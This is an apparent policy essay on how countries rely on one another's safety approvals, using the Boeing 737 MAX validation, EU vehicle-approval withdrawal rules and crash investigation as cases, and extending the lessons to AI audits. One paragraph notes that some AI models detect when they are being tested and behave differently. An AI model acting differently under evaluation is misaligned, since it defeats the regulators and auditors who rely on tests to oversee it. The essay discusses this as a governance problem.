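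Some of the most useful findings came from checking Boeing's documents against a simulator. When EASA's pilots tried combinations of failures, the results did not always match. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems in half a second, but EASA allowed one second. Boeing had also not suitably tested the effect of a sensor failure during a certain type of high-precision approach, so EASA ran its own simulator tests. The results did not fully meet EASA's regulatory objective, and it banned the MAX from flying such approaches in Europe.

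EASA's first validation paid special attention to how pilots deal with unreliable airspeed readings, which a failed angle sensor can cause. The later simulator sessions showed that the 2017 procedure for handling these readings gave the crew too much to do. A host can choose the right subject and still miss the problem if it doesn't test the procedure with pilots.

Ky said that EASA had not relied on others for its flight and simulator tests. This was true except for one failure case, where EASA drew partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

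EASA also got Boeing to commit to making the angle readings more reliable, on the larger MAX 10 from the start and on existing aircraft later. Aviacionline's *EASA may require safety modifications for the Boeing 737 MAX* describes this as a condition the FAA had not requested. The FAA certified the MAX 10 with an enhanced system on 20 October 2026, and airlines must update the older MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). A host's independent review can thus improve the product in its home country too.

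### How the arrangement changed

Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports that in January 2021 Ky admitted EASA had been "not doing enough" to assess American aircraft independently, and promised more involvement in safety-critical systems. He did not think this required a new agreement, telling Aviation Week in the interview *Ky* that the existing one was worded broadly enough and that the lessons concerned internal processes.

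EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, which it shares with the FAA, contains the detailed rules. The seventh revision took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The procedures provide three routes.

| Route | Typical use | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repairs | Nothing, because the home approval counts |
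| Streamlined validation | "Basic" projects that need a new certificate | Issues its own certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical review |
| Technical validation | New airliners, new technology, subjects on the host's list of safety concerns | May examine the matters that put the project on this route |

These rules still strongly favour reliance. The home authority decides whether a project is basic, and the host must follow that decision even if it disagrees, though it can raise the matter in a separate review. On the third route, the host must justify each request to read a test report and get its own managers' approval. The usual justifications are that the issue is new to the host or resembles the cause of an earlier accident.

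A new version of MCAS would now attract attention because regulators remember the old one. But to spot an unfamiliar danger, the host regulator still depends on the application to list the novel features, a step that failed in 2017.

The change in practice may matter more than the text. When the FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other critical areas (FAA, 2026). A host regulator can learn something about who did the checking from that statement, which it could not learn from the certificate alone. The agencies have also repaired their relations. EASA's current head calls them "trustful partners" in Air Freight News' *Europe's aviation agency touts improving ties with FAA, Boeing*, and Aviación al Día reports that they are preparing a data-sharing agreement.

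In EASA's letter to the FAA, *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft*, the two agencies agree to rely on each other more for low-risk small-aircraft projects so they can concentrate on innovative and riskier ones. This is a sensible general rule. Under it, a host regulator should rely on foreign work for a car's brakes and look more closely at the software that controls when they are applied.

### Lenient authorities, foreign voters and lost reasons

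If one approval opens many markets, makers have a reason to seek the most lenient authority. Boeing can't do this, because the FAA is responsible for aircraft designed in America, but a carmaker can apply to any EU country. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn, and found a European certification body willing to approve it.

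Defenders of reliance answer that common rules set a minimum, and that an authority with a poor reputation will lose the trust of the others. A maker may also choose an authority because it is fast or knows the technology. The defenders' answer is good where hosts are free to refuse an approval, but where a treaty obliges them to accept it, a poor reputation does little harm to a lenient authority. A host that can refuse should ask the maker whether it approached any other authority first, and what that authority said.

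The home regulator also answers to its own parliament and voters, who may care about local jobs. A US congressional committee described "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. However, people in the home country usually use the product too, and often first, so their regulator has a strong reason to protect them. After the MAX crashes, Congress investigated and tightened the law, which benefits everyone who flies. But this protects a host country only from dangers the two countries share, and Dutch voters have no particular reason to ask how a car behaves on icy roads in Finland.

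The reasons and data behind an approval get lost as it passes from one office to the next. The amount of work behind the word "certified" also varies between agencies. GAO found that before the FAA approves a design, it checks that the file is complete and looks at high-risk decisions, but does not usually review the technical basis. EASA says its engineers do review it. GAO could not tell whether this difference affects safety.

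A host regulator needs the home authority's whole file and a short account of what that authority tested itself, what it accepted from the maker, and where its own experts disagreed. The file alone can be too hard to assess. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had two weeks with Boeing's documents on the flight controls, and found them so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to tell whether the design complied.

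### Ten regulators and one fault

Suppose a product has a serious fault, and a regulator who examines it has a 10% chance of missing the fault. Ten countries are deciding whether to approve the product. Each can make its own assessment, or nine can copy the tenth.

| | Ten independent assessments | One assessment, nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries that admit the faulty product | 1 | 1 |
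| Chance that at least one country misses the fault | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

When countries copy one regulator's approval, a mistake by that regulator is repeated in all of them, and no country is left to warn the others. Independent assessments lead to the same number of mistaken approvals on average, but at least one country will almost certainly notice the problem, and the rest can then look again.

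Real assessments are never fully independent, because the regulators all read the maker's file. Suppose a system has a fault, there is a 5% chance that the file hides it from every reader, and each regulator's overall chance of missing it is 10%. A second regulator who reads the file reduces the chance that everyone misses the fault from 10% to 5.3%. Eight more readers reduce it only to 5.0%. A regulator who ran a different kind of test, with an even chance of exposing the hidden fault, would halve that to 2.5%. Countries that want to protect one another should therefore divide up the tests rather than all read the same documents.

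Independent reviews also make it more likely that a safe product will be rejected somewhere. If ten regulators decide independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe product, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. An objection from one country should make the others look again, but it shouldn't automatically stop them from approving the product. Shared systems also spread corrections as well as mistakes. The FAA's instruction after the Lion Air crash reached European airlines within a day, although that correction was inadequate.

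### AI evaluations are not ready for automatic recognition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already scores countries on their readiness to recognise one another's AI certificates. One criterion is whether a country's accreditation body, which checks laboratories and certifiers, belongs to an international recognition arrangement. These arrangements were not made for AI, so a country could meet the criterion because its laboratories are good at testing other things, such as steel.

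Countries would first have to agree on what counts as passing an evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments tend to name the same kinds of evaluation but not state thresholds. Only two of the jurisdictions mention testing whether people can stop or override a system.

Regulators would also need auditors they can trust. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes AI audits as typically ad hoc and commissioned by the seller. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor and about two thirds were only concepts or proposals.

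Independence means more than having no financial interest. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits on impartiality, on whether the auditor depends on the same underlying technology as the system, and on the quality of the evidence. Of these, ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for certifiers of AI management systems, covers only impartiality. The second grade addresses correlated error, since two honest auditors in different countries who both grade a chatbot's answers with the same language model will tend to miss the same failures.

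Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that a developer may see how its model behaves both in tests and in use, while regulators see only the tests. It suggests that several countries' AI institutes jointly keep a register of which safety claims an institute has audited and with what restrictions. This would be more useful to a host than a certificate, because the host could see which claims nobody had checked. *AI Deployment Authorisation* recommends a formal permit for AI, like an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, but the 737 MAX was certified before its two fatal crashes.

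### What a host can keep for itself

A host regulator that relies on another can still require the full file and a local test of whatever the gap analysis found. It should choose the test cases itself and withhold them from the maker until the day of the test. It can also pick a few results from the maker's documents and try to reproduce them, as EASA did in the simulator.

A staged permit limits how many people can use a system, or where, until local evidence accumulates. Suppose a car has a serious failure once per million kilometres, each car drives 1,000 kilometres a month, and the authority needs a month to trace a failure to the software. With 50,000 cars on the road, there will be about 50 more failures that month. With 500 cars, there will probably be one or none. But 500 cars take six months to cover three million kilometres, and a Finnish permit that ran from April to September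 would provide no evidence about driving on ice.

California has used both limits and suspension. In August 2023, after a series of incidents, its Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halve its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

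The accusation shows why the host needs to receive incident reports directly, with the original recordings. A monthly report to RDW helps Finland only if RDW passes it on. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test of these systems will come from experience on the road. If so, other authorities should see the results too, not only the one that approved the system.

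### Who may withdraw a shared approval

Under EU law, the authority that granted a vehicle's approval is the one that withdraws it. This caused a dispute in 2016, when Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of using software to switch off emission controls. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed, and in 2017 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Italy.

The present rules give other countries more power. Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires an authority that finds an approval in breach of the regulation to refuse to recognise it and notify the authority that granted it. If the granting authority agrees within a month, it must withdraw the approval. If it objects, the Commission consults the member states and decides. A country can also restrict vehicles that pose a serious risk, even if their approval is valid,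 and the Commission rules on any dispute.

The provisional approval of Tesla's system is a special case. Other countries chose to accept it, but Article 39 doesn't appear to set out how they can withdraw their acceptance, so they would probably have to show a breach or a serious risk. If the EU refuses its authorisation and the approval lapses, countries that accepted it may still allow the sale of cars built under it beforehand, so the system could stay on the road. The EU can also attach restrictions to an authorisation, which could make it a staged permit, although the approval must remain valid for at least 36 months.

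Under the AI Act's safeguard procedure, one country's restriction can extend to all the others. If a Finnish authority finds that a Spanish company's high-risk hiring software breaks the Act by marking down Swedish-speaking applicants, it orders the company to correct or withdraw the software within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, Finland can provisionally ban the software on its own market and must notify the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months to decide, and Finland must lift the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified. A country can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For general-purpose models, only the Commission can order a withdrawal under the Act.

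### A European body to investigate crashes

All these powers depend on someone finding out why a crash happened. In the United States, NHTSA can order recalls, and the separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded its investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-off system. Several European countries have approved BlueCruise for motorways but, as ETSC pointed out, the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine how it performs there.

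ETSC has asked for an independent EU agency to fill this gap. It repeated the request in *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe* (2025), after NHTSA opened an investigation covering almost 2.9 million Teslas. ETSC says no EU body is equipped to monitor assisted driving on the road, investigate crashes or require makers to correct faults.

The case for a common investigator is strong. If an assistance system contributed to 27 serious crashes a year across the EU, the average country would see one, and its police would probably blame the driver. Only an investigator who saw all 27 could notice that the cars had made the same mistake. An independent investigator would also spare RDW from judging its own decision.

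The third part of ETSC's complaint is weaker, because the Commission can already order corrective measures for vehicles that break the rules or pose a serious risk. Giving the new agency that power would also be unwise. The NTSB can criticise NHTSA freely because it doesn't approve or recall cars itself. A European investigator would need access to carmakers' crash recordings and a duty to publish its findings, but the authorities it may have to criticise should keep the power to suspend a system.
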